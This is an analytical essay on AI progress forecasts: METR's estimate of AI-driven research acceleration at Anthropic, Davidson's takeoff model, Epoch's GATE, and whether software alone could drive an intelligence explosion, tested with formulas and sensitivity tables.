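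The table applies this reasoning to METR's figures, assuming that software normally provides 60% of progress and that AI causes 80% of the acceleration. The 60% figure is in line with Epoch AI's estimates of tenfold yearly gains in efficiency and fivefold growth in training compute.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before | Part due to AI | Implied speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
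| Lowest of METR's analyses | 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.32 | 2.4 |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 1.72 | 4.8 |
| Highest of METR's analyses | 2.9 | 2.52 | 12 |

A 2.6-fold range in the pace becomes a nearly tenfold range in the work of researchers. Cotra estimates that the speed-up needed today is about 10, higher than the 4.8 in the table, because several months of faster progress have used up the easier improvements. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12. This is weak confirmation, because the reports come from polls that employees answered with emojis.

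The choice between 1.9 and 1.4 also determines how surprising the result is. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. With models from all developers included, the part due to AI is 1.32, just above his range. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when its Mythos model arrived, followed by growth at the old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make a single jump hard to believe. A jump would bring later milestones forward by a fixed amount, whereas faster growth would shorten the whole remaining wait.

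Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, so the 80% is harder to assess than the pace.

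Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the estimated share due to AI is too high. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. If experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI. He thinks this is likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more compute for experiments. He argues from incentives and has no figures for what Anthropic did.

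Tadepalli also doubts that researchers have become several times faster. By his calculation, if AI made them seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. That implies a labour speed-up of about 1.3 times and overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. This comparison understates the total effect of AI because GPT-5.2 was already useful for research, so Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher, though not by much.

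If he is right, the filtered median of February 2027 has little support, because the forecasters obtained it by requiring a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Filtering also treats an uncertain estimate as exact. In the model, a speed-up that large had a prior probability of 4%, or odds of 24 to 1 against. METR's evidence would make it more likely than not only if that evidence were more than 24 times as probable with the speed-up as without it. The estimate could reasonably have been anywhere between 1.3 and 3, so the evidence is probably not that strong. The forecasters could fairly answer that their model had not predicted what was happening, so its 4% deserved little trust, and they did go on to look for errors in it. But that is also a reason to trust the dates from the filtered runs less, since they come from the same model.

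The case for shorter timelines does not depend entirely on AI having caused the speedup in progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that anyone who accepts the speedup but doubts that AI caused it should conclude that research effort now produces more progress than before. Faster growth in experiment compute could also explain the speedup, but it would affect later dates less if Anthropic could not sustain it.

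The forecasters also extrapolate from two other kinds of evidence. The trend in self-reported uplift gives mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated give late 2027. These two results are not fully independent, because both depend on information from the same company.

The METR estimate changed Lifland's forecast more than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo already expected an Automated Coder in November 2027, and moved his date for a Superhuman AI Researcher forward by about a year. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, had been January 2030, so his forecast moved by more than two years.

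Whether the new conclusion survives depends on its date. Suppose that in November 2026 a Superhuman AI Researcher was two years away at the old pace, and that the new, faster pace stays constant. At 1.9 times the old pace it arrives around the end of 2027, at 1.4 times in April 2028, and at 1.1 times in September 2028. An ordinary disagreement about which models to include can therefore make "in 2027" fail, while "before 2030" holds at all three paces. If it were four years away at the old pace, "before 2030" would fail at 1.1 times but hold at 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a probability somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown.

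## Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

People who agree on when AI will match human workers can still disagree about how quickly the world will change around that date. Ajeya Cotra thinks this difference explains most of the remaining disagreement about AI risk. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she suggests that many people who are not very worried expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon but think it will transform the world slowly.

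Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built a model to estimate how long takeoff would last. He kept most of Cotra's biological anchors distribution for the compute needed. He added AI's help with research and a surge of investment once companies and governments see what AI is worth.

### From 20% of tasks to all of them

Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. Automating the first 20% would add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. He calls an AI that can do all the tasks AGI.

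Davidson's central estimate is that training AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The effective-compute gap is the ratio of this requirement to the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do 20% of tasks. He puts the gap at four orders of magnitude, so training the less capable AI would take 10³² FLOP, but he thinks anything from one to eight orders is plausible.

The evidence for the size of the gap is weak. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which implies about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of human brain size with IQ suggest about two. If 20% of tasks need only training with quick feedback and the rest need feedback that takes weeks or months, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude.

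A reviewer objected to this reasoning in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The gap should compare the easiest useful task for AI with the hardest, and differences between human brains, or between weak and strong players of one game, give at best lower bounds on that gap. Davidson appeared to average several of these lower bounds, which makes the estimate too low. It would be better to use roughly the highest of them. This is a good objection, and it implies a wider gap and a slower takeoff.

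### How AI speeds up its own development

Davidson expected the effective compute of the largest training run to grow, without AI's help, by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, and by 0.4 once the run used as large a share of the world's AI chips as it could. At these rates, crossing the gap takes about 8 years in a simple calculation and 12 in his detailed simulation.

In the simulation, investment takes off when AI can automate about 6% of tasks. Human effort in software research then grows 25% a year and in hardware research 17%. Better software and chips allow larger training runs, which produce AIs that can do more of the research. They also allow companies to run more copies of those AIs. The *Takeoff speeds report*, which sets out the argument in full, gives a simple formula for the growth rate of research input:

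(1 − f) × g_L + f × g_C

Here f is the fraction of research tasks that AI does, g_L is the growth rate of human effort and g_C is the growth rate of effective compute. Human effort grows at 25% a year. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI's contribution exceeds that 25% once AI does a quarter of the tasks. Davidson thought around 35% of tasks was more realistic, because the tasks left to humans would hold research back.

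With this feedback, the best-guess takeoff shrinks from 12 years to 5. Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times with random inputs and got a median of 2.9 years. The median is shorter than the best guess partly because the random inputs allow AI research to be easier to automate than other work. Davidson also discarded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate a noticeable part of the economy, which reduced the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

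### Errors in the requirement and errors in the gap

Leave out AI's help for a moment, and suppose effective compute grows by s orders of magnitude a year from its present level E. If the requirement is R and the gap is G, then

years until takeoff starts = log₁₀(R / (G × E)) / s

years until takeoff ends = log₁₀(R / E) / s

length of takeoff = log₁₀(G) / s

In these formulas, raising the requirement R delays the start and end of takeoff equally, so its length doesn't change. Widening the gap G makes takeoff start earlier and last longer, but doesn't change the date AGI arrives.

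The table applies these formulas, starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020. It uses the model's assumed growth of 3.6-fold per year, except in the last row, which uses Crox's newer figure of 10.7-fold.

| Case | AI can do 20% of tasks | AI can do all tasks | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 2036 | 2043 | 7 years |
| Requirement 1,000 times higher | 2041 | 2048 | 7 years |
| Gap 1,000 times wider | 2030 | 2043 | 13 years |
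| Growth of 10.7-fold a year | 2028 | 2032 | 4 years |

In the full model, the requirement and the gap each affect both when AGI arrives and how long takeoff lasts. With the requirement fixed, a wider gap makes AGI arrive earlier, because AI starts helping with research sooner. A lower requirement shortens takeoff, because it leaves less room for a wide gap and because companies reach takeoff while they can still greatly increase the share of the world's chips they devote to one training run.

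Davidson tested the effect of the requirement by lowering its median from about 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP.

| Result | Median requirement 10³⁶ | Median requirement 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation possible, median | 2043 | 2034 |
| Full automation possible, 80th percentile | 2070 | 2044 |
| Takeoff, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

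So an error of five orders of magnitude moves the median date by nearly ten years and the median length of takeoff by a little over one year. But that one year makes takeoff about 40% shorter, which is why the requirement still came first when Davidson ranked the inputs by their effect on takeoff length. The gap came second, followed in order by the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, the returns to software research, how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, and the strength of bottlenecks.

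That ranking comes from moving one input at a time between a cautious and an aggressive value. Epoch AI, which programmed the model, calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis" in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The reviewer wanted to know how much each input matters on average across the possible values of the others, and how much each pair matters together. The random runs combine errors, but only within the range Davidson chose for each input.

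### "Takeoff takes years, not decades"

This can be read as the claim that less than ten years pass between 20% and full automation. In the main set of random runs, 80% of takeoffs last less than 7.6 years and 90% less than 12.5, so the claim holds in roughly 85% of them. These percentages exclude runs that don't reach full automation before 2100, which make up at least a tenth of the total. Davidson himself estimated an 80% chance that the claim holds, after allowing for practical delays and sudden jumps in ability.

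The widest gap he considered plausible, eight orders of magnitude, is 10,000 times his central estimate. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, it would cross this gap in less than eight years even without help from AI. At 3.6-fold growth it would take more than 14 years, but a roughly 1.5-fold speed-up from AI would bring this under ten, and the speed-up in his simulations was about 2.5-fold. Takeoff lasts for decades only if the gap is wide, growth is slow and AI contributes little to research. So the conclusion survives an error of four orders of magnitude in the gap unless at least one of the other two assumptions is also wrong.

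It is much less certain that takeoff would last even one year. At 10.7-fold growth with a 2.5-fold speed-up from AI, the central gap takes about 19 months to cross, and a gap of two orders of magnitude takes nine months. A hundredfold error in the gap is well within Davidson's range. He put the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year at over 20%, partly because he thought progress might jump across even a wide gap.

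The model covers what AI could do and leaves out how regulation, caution and the work of reorganising companies could delay its use. Davidson expected these delays to be short in AI research itself, where there are no customers to persuade. The reviewer saw a problem with using a narrower gap to stand in for the delays, because growth that accelerates without limit requires the delay between inventing something and using it to shrink towards zero, and Davidson had not argued that it would.

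### "Human-level AI arrives by 2050"

With the other inputs at their best estimates, Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2038 if it requires 10³³ FLOP, in 2044 if it requires 10³⁶ and in 2050 if it requires 10³⁹. (He widened the gap along with the requirement, from three orders of magnitude to four and then six.) The conclusion that AGI will arrive by 2050 only just survives if the central estimate of 10³⁶ FLOP is three orders of magnitude too low, and the conclusion that it will arrive by 2040 does not hold even if that estimate is right.

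The newer growth figures moved the date more. When Crox reran the model with them, the median moved from 2043 to 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten. AI Futures Project puts the original date at 2040, using Davidson's chosen settings, and the updated date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Each order of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by about two years, so an error in the requirement alone would have to be six or seven orders of magnitude to move the original date by 13 years. If the faster growth continued, "by 2050" would still hold with a requirement more than ten million times higher, by the simple calculation above.

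Two structural assumptions could also move the date. One is that, in the main version of the model, developers can't make up for a smaller training run by giving an AI more computing power when it runs. Allowing this brings AGI forward by about five years, and the reviewer thought the case for including it was very strong.

The model also assumes that a better algorithm multiplies the value of computation by the same factor at every scale. The reviewer cited a comparison in which transformers, the networks behind current language models, had a growing advantage over an older design as compute increased. If that pattern held from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, the model would understate the gain from one such advance by a factor of about 150. Three such advances would raise the error to a factor of more than a million, or about 13 years at the original rate. One comparison of two designs is weak support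 for such a long extrapolation, but none of the 10,000 runs could have revealed the problem.

### When bottlenecks limit economic growth

Many economists expect slower change because tasks depend on one another. If AI writes a building's plans for almost nothing, someone still has to pour the concrete. As automated tasks become cheap, the remaining ones take up more of total spending and limit how fast things change.

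How tightly they do so depends on a parameter called ρ (rho), which describes how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. At zero or above, enough AI labour can raise output without limit. Below zero, output has a maximum. If AI automates a fraction x of tasks and does unlimited amounts of them, while people move to the rest, output rises by a factor of

(1 − x)^(1/ρ − 1)

Davidson's best guess for ρ was −0.5, so fully exploiting the automation of half of all tasks would raise output eightfold. When one input stays fixed and all others grow without limit, a similar formula gives the maximum factor by which output can rise as w^(1/ρ), where w is the fixed input's initial share of income. The table uses a share of one half for physical capital (machines and buildings), as the *Takeoff speeds report* does.

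| ρ | AI automates half of tasks | AI does all cognitive work, capital fixed | Only an input with a 10% share is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or above | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| −0.1 | 2,048-fold | 1,024-fold | 10 billion-fold |
| −0.2 | 64-fold | 32-fold | 100,000-fold |
| −0.5 | 8-fold | 4-fold | 100-fold |
| −1 | 4-fold | 2-fold | 10-fold |
| −2 | 2.8-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.2-fold |

Because ρ is part of an exponent, a tenfold error, from −0.1 to −1, reduces the maximum in the middle column from about a thousandfold to twofold. No claim about how far AI could raise output from today's factories survives an error of that size. Davidson's summary gives a maximum of about sixfold with capital fixed, and the full report gives about fourfold. He called his numbers for these bottlenecks a "wild guess".

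If the world economy grew 30% a year for a decade, it would become almost 14 times larger. With capital fixed, this is possible only if ρ is above about −0.26. But the world would build more capital in that time, and each doubling of capital doubles the maximum output. Growth would then be limited by how quickly people and machines can build factories, power stations and robots. In Davidson's median results, world output has a doubling time of 2.4 years when full automation is two years away, and 0.7 years when it is one year away. He thought these rates were too high because the model leaves out delays in using AI.

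Research may be less constrained than production. Davidson guessed that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment could speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. For chip design to accelerate through its own feedback, (1 − α) × r must exceed 1, where α is the share of research done by equipment and r is the number of doublings in chip performance per doubling of cumulative research. His estimates of α = 0.3 and r = 5 give 3.5. The condition would still hold if r were a third of his estimate, but not if it were a tenth, and manufacturing delays would slow the feedback either way. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that labour and computing power probably substitute for each other more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other fields suggest.

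The economists' objection counts strongly against forecasts of explosive growth in output, but less against arguments about danger, because AI could become far more capable than people while output grows only severalfold. For this reason, Davidson focused on what AI can do, and warned that the economic signs might appear long after the dangerous abilities.

### GATE and the choice to invest

Davidson had to assume how investment would respond to better AI, and he called those assumptions "hacky". Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates the response instead. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, AI chips, research and ordinary capital to make consumption over time as valuable as possible. More investment leads to more automation and a larger economy, which can then invest more. Chips cost more when they are built faster, so the planner cannot buy everything at once.

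AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median inputs give AGI in 2034. That is close to the updated dates from Davidson's model, but both models take their compute requirement from biological anchors, so their agreement is little evidence that the requirement is right.

Software efficiency S in *GATE* grows at the rate

θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

I is spending on software research, θ sets how productive that spending is, λ how well research scales with money, and φ how much harder each improvement is than the last. Hardware follows an equation of the same form. If spending grew steadily at 25% a year, λ were 1, and the estimate of θ were ten times too high, software would eventually reach each level of efficiency about ten years later than forecast. With λ at 0.5, the delay would be about 21 years. Errors in λ and φ are worse, since in the long run each doubling of spending produces λ/φ doublings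 of efficiency. These figures are only a guide, because the planner in the model would adjust spending.

The date is much less sensitive to how well extra computation when running a model can replace training. In GATE's example, a hundredfold increase in the computation used to run a model is worth a tenfold larger training run. At the other end of the paper's range, it would be worth a hundredfold larger run. At recent growth rates, that tenfold difference amounts to about one year.

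Conclusions about the economy depend more on which version of GATE someone runs. Users can include an input that nobody can produce more of, such as land. If ρ is below zero, output then has a permanent maximum, because GATE includes no productivity growth from outside AI. Leaving this input out removes that particular limit. Users also choose between two extremes: workers whose tasks AI takes over either move smoothly to other tasks or never work again. By the formula above, with ρ at −0.5 and half of tasks automated, the maximum gain is eightfold if they move and fourfold if they don't. All these choices allow a short-lived acceleration, but not all of them allow growth to stay explosive.

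The paper describes several limitations of GATE. The model cannot show how research outside AI would affect productivity, and it treats the set of tasks as fixed, although automation may create new ones. It leaves out shortages of training data and the possibility that manual and mental tasks differ in how hard they are to automate. It also leaves out competition between companies, which the paper defers to later work, so it is a poor guide to what real firms will spend. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance exactly how much automation each increase in compute will bring. Optional settings add uncertainty and let investors ignore benefits that go to others. Both would usually reduce investment and delay automation.

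## The software intelligence explosion and the returns to research

Davidson's takeoff model and GATE both let computing power grow while AI improves. The narrower claim to test here is that, once AI does all AI research, software progress keeps accelerating even if no chips are added. AI would improve the software it runs on, which would let the same chips do the work of more researchers, or more capable ones, who would then improve the software even faster. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion, and Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that it could happen.

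The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that it might not. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so a growing workforce of AI researchers could still make slower and slower progress.

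### When each doubling takes less time

Suppose software efficiency S depends on E, the total research effort so far, in the following way:

S ∝ E^r

The exponent r measures the returns to software research. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so its monthly research effort is proportional to S.

To double S, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But AI also supplies effort twice as fast after each doubling. Dividing the first factor by the second shows that each doubling takes

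2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The critical value of r is 1. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last and progress accelerates. At r = 0.8, each takes 1.19 times as long and progress slows down. An estimate of 1.2 needs to be only 20% too high for the claim to be false.

### Estimates of r

If research effort and software efficiency have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the efficiency of AI on fixed tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. The growth rates are the natural logarithms of these figures, 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 1.07.

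He compares this with earlier estimates. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, based theirs on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made one for vision and one for language models, and Ege Erdil and colleagues made one for computer chess. The last column shows each central estimate converted using the formula above.

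| Estimate | Central r | Range | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| Tadepalli, several sources | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Davidson and Houlden, vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Ho and Whitfill, vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |

Eth and Davidson give only a range, from 1 to 4. The language-model estimate is the most relevant one in the table and the only one whose entire range is above 1. But Ho and Whitfill themselves think the whole debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise.

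Ordinary choices about what to count can move r across the threshold. Tadepalli counts only staff as research effort. Cunningham and colleagues also count the computing power that companies use for experiments, and put the growth of both at about threefold a year. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency growth by this figure gives an r of 0.84 instead of 1.07. But with the same growth in effort, Epoch AI's best guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year would give an r of 2.1.

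Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, as they can in the simple model. That would imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI cannot do some tasks at all, however many copies a company runs. People still have to do them, so progress accelerates only if the share of such tasks also shrinks fast enough.

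To estimate how fast it shrinks, he combines METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. This gives returns of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle.

Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of draws. They held in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence.

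These estimates concern what happens when AI does all or nearly all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated research already sustains its own acceleration. They calculate that, with returns to research of 1, it would if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research 15% more productive. The fourfold productivity gain in Anthropic's staff survey came as the company's models gained 16 points, or about 9% per point. Even this probably inflated figure is below 15%, so research does not yet appear to sustain its own acceleration, although they expect the gain per point to rise. This conclusion is fragile too, because the threshold depends on the returns to research. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, it would fall to about 8%, which is below the survey's 9%.

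### How fast and how far

The initial speed of progress matters as well as whether it accelerates, because a slow acceleration might matter less than a very fast start. Davidson and Houlden simulated what happens after AI takes over the research, using three uncertain inputs: r, the initial speed-up in software progress (2 to 32 times), and how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits (6 to 16 orders of magnitude).

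They estimated a roughly 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including gains from better hardware.

To see the effect of each input, suppose software efficiency tripled every year while people did the research, doubling every seven and a half months. An initial eightfold speed-up would shorten the first doubling to about one month. The table shows how long software would then take to improve by various factors, ignoring physical limits.

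| r | Tenfold | 1,000-fold | Million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17 months | over 1,000 years | millions of years |
| 0.8 | 4 months | 2 years | 13 years |
| 1.0 | 3 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 3 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 3.6 | 2 months | 2.5 months | 2.5 months |

The first tenfold improvement takes about as long whether r is 0.8 or 1.2, but a million-fold improvement takes eight months at 1.2 and thirteen years at 0.8. Even at 0.8, where progress slows from the first month, software becomes about 100 times more efficient in the first year, compared with three times in a year of human research. An explosion that "fizzles" by the definition used here could therefore still be very disruptive.

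All the times in the table are inversely proportional to the initial speed-up. If the speed-up is two instead of eight, a 1,000-fold improvement at r = 1.2 takes about two years, the same as at r = 0.8 with a speed-up of eight. So for an improvement of this size, a fourfold error in the speed-up matters about as much as a 1.5-fold error in r. A tenfold error in the speed-up changes months into years, but it cannot turn slowing progress into accelerating progress.

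Physical limits matter mainly when r is above 1. At r = 1.2, going from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement would take less than a month, so how capable AI becomes depends almost entirely on the limit. At r = 0.8, software needs 13 years to improve by even 6 orders of magnitude.

The range for the limits came from people's estimates of how much more efficient than the human brain AI software could become. In a comment on the post, the report's co-author agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulations, and that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions. By the calculation above, nearly all of that extra probability would come from runs in which r is above 1.

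### Whether experiments limit the pace

Critics of the software explosion say that AI research depends on experiments, which need chips, so beyond some point additional AI researchers would only be waiting for results. An economic version of this objection uses the substitution parameter ρ from Davidson's takeoff model. If ρ is below zero, software progress has a maximum speed while computing power stays fixed. Epoch AI took a ρ of about −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing. In Forethought's post on compute bottlenecks, Davidson calculates that this value would limit software progress to six times today's pace, however many superintelligent researchers a company had.

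Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this does to the condition for an explosion. They use the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far companies shift between computing power and staff when the relative price changes. It has three cases:

- Above 1, which corresponds to a positive ρ, AI labour can replace experiments well enough that the condition is still r > 1.
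- At exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research. If labour and computing power matter equally, r has to exceed 2.
- Below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could have caused one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

They then estimated the elasticity from the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by buying much more computing power per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. The first estimate was 2.58, which means a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

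But experiments on larger models also need more computing power. In another version of the analysis, Whitfill and Wu replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. This time the estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in their economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, adding researchers doesn't help unless the company also runs more experiments.

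So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on what we assume researchers need. There is some reason to prefer the version with large experiments, because if the first model were right, adding the size of training runs should not have changed its estimate. But the data for this version are worse. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing power between research and training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

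Davidson had already given several reasons to expect weaker bottlenecks than the manufacturing figures suggest:

- Studies of factories measure what happens when the ratio of workers to equipment changes about twofold. A software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.
- They measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Eight AI researchers in a survey gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.
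- Over longer periods, industries reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in weeks.
- More efficient software lets a company run more experiments of a given quality on the same chips.

The last point could restore the original condition. If the number of useful experiments and the amount of AI labour both grow in proportion to software efficiency, neither input is fixed and r above 1 is enough. A critic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models are useful, and that better software does not increase their number because companies use the efficiency gains to train more capable models. Davidson replies that the world could run fewer experiments near the size of the largest training runs in 2025 than ten years earlier, yet software progress had not slowed.

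One commenter also argued that history counts against treating computing power and research labour as poor substitutes. Over 13 years, computing power for experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude and human research effort by only three or four, so labour should have become a severe bottleneck if they were poor substitutes. Davidson found this fairly compelling against the simple version of the objection, but less so against the version based on large experiments, because the number of those has changed far less. He thought another of the commenter's arguments was stronger. It compares OpenAI with a company that has the same chips but whose researchers think ten times more slowly and are no better than OpenAI's average employee. If that company would progress ten times more slowly, it would be odd if researchers who were better than today's and ten times faster made hardly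 any difference.

Davidson concluded that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, and that a bottleneck would matter only in the later stages of an explosion. His formula suggests that it could matter somewhat earlier. With equal weight on labour and computing power, 1,000 times as much AI labour makes progress 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. With 100,000 times as much labour, the figures are 316 and 20. He gave a 10–40% chance that software alone would raise effective compute by at least five orders of magnitude within a year.

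### Software gains that depend on scale

Better software might also need larger training runs to be useful. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most computing power to find and test. A company with fixed hardware might therefore be unable to find them.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured how much past progress depended on scale by retraining older designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolating the results to the largest training runs. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. If only this part counted, Tadepalli's method would give an r of about 0.1, and each doubling would take hundreds of times as long as the last. He includes the figure as one of four sources for his estimate.

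An r of 0.1 is probably much too low, because hardware fixed at today's level is still enormous by 2012 standards, and developers may not have found all the improvements that work at that scale. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers found methods suited to large training runs because companies kept making the runs larger. If hardware stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of the hardware they had, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent.

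Recent tests of AI agents give another reason for doubt. METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The curve of agent progress against spending comes from a single run, and future agents may do better. Still, the result shows that spending more on AI labour is a poor substitute for better AI on at least one real research problem.

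### The AI Futures Model after coding is automated

The AI Futures Model treats the quality of research decisions as the main source of any explosion. Its forecasters call this "research taste", which includes choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. They expect faster coding to matter less and less once a company can write more experiments than it has the computing power to run.

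AI Futures Project isolated the feedback from research taste by considering a company whose AI had fully automated research but whose coding ability and computing power no longer improved. Whether progress accelerates then depends on how much more the best human researchers get out of an experiment than typical ones do, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas become harder to find.

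In the median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the one before, which would correspond to an r of about 0.8 in the simple model above. Doublings get shorter in 38% of runs. The takeoff forecast for AI 2027 had assumed that each doubling would take about 0.7 times as long as the last, equivalent to an r of about 2. Doublings shorten at least that quickly in only 17% of the new model's runs. Most of the change comes from a new estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, which the forecasters based on how long AI has taken to go from the level of weak humans to that of strong ones on various tasks.

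The two models, published eight months apart by largely the same people, differ on whether an explosion is the typical outcome, but their takeoff forecasts overlap considerably. In the new model, there is a 38% chance that the time from a superhuman coder to superintelligence is as short as AI 2027's median. That is more than twice the share of runs in which research taste alone improves that quickly. Computing power also grows during takeoff in the new model, which it didn't in the old one, and better coding helps a little.

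With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year and 43% within three. Superintelligence here means an AI whose lead over the best humans at almost every cognitive task is twice their lead over a typical professional. Lifland raised his own probabilities to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. Most of the added probability is for takeoffs of one to three years, which are long enough for AI's work on chips to have an effect.

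### Fast progress without a software explosion

AI can become far more capable within a few years even if r is below 1, because hardware does not in fact stay fixed. Suppose the computing power available for AI research grows at a steady rate g, and research effort is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by computing power. If r is below 1, effective compute eventually grows at the rate

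g / (1 − r)

At r = 0.8, this is five times the hardware's growth rate. The table converts it into growth per year, leaving out physical limits and any shortage of experiments.

| Yearly growth of computing power | r = 0.4 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 7.6-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 4.6-fold | 10-fold | 98-fold |

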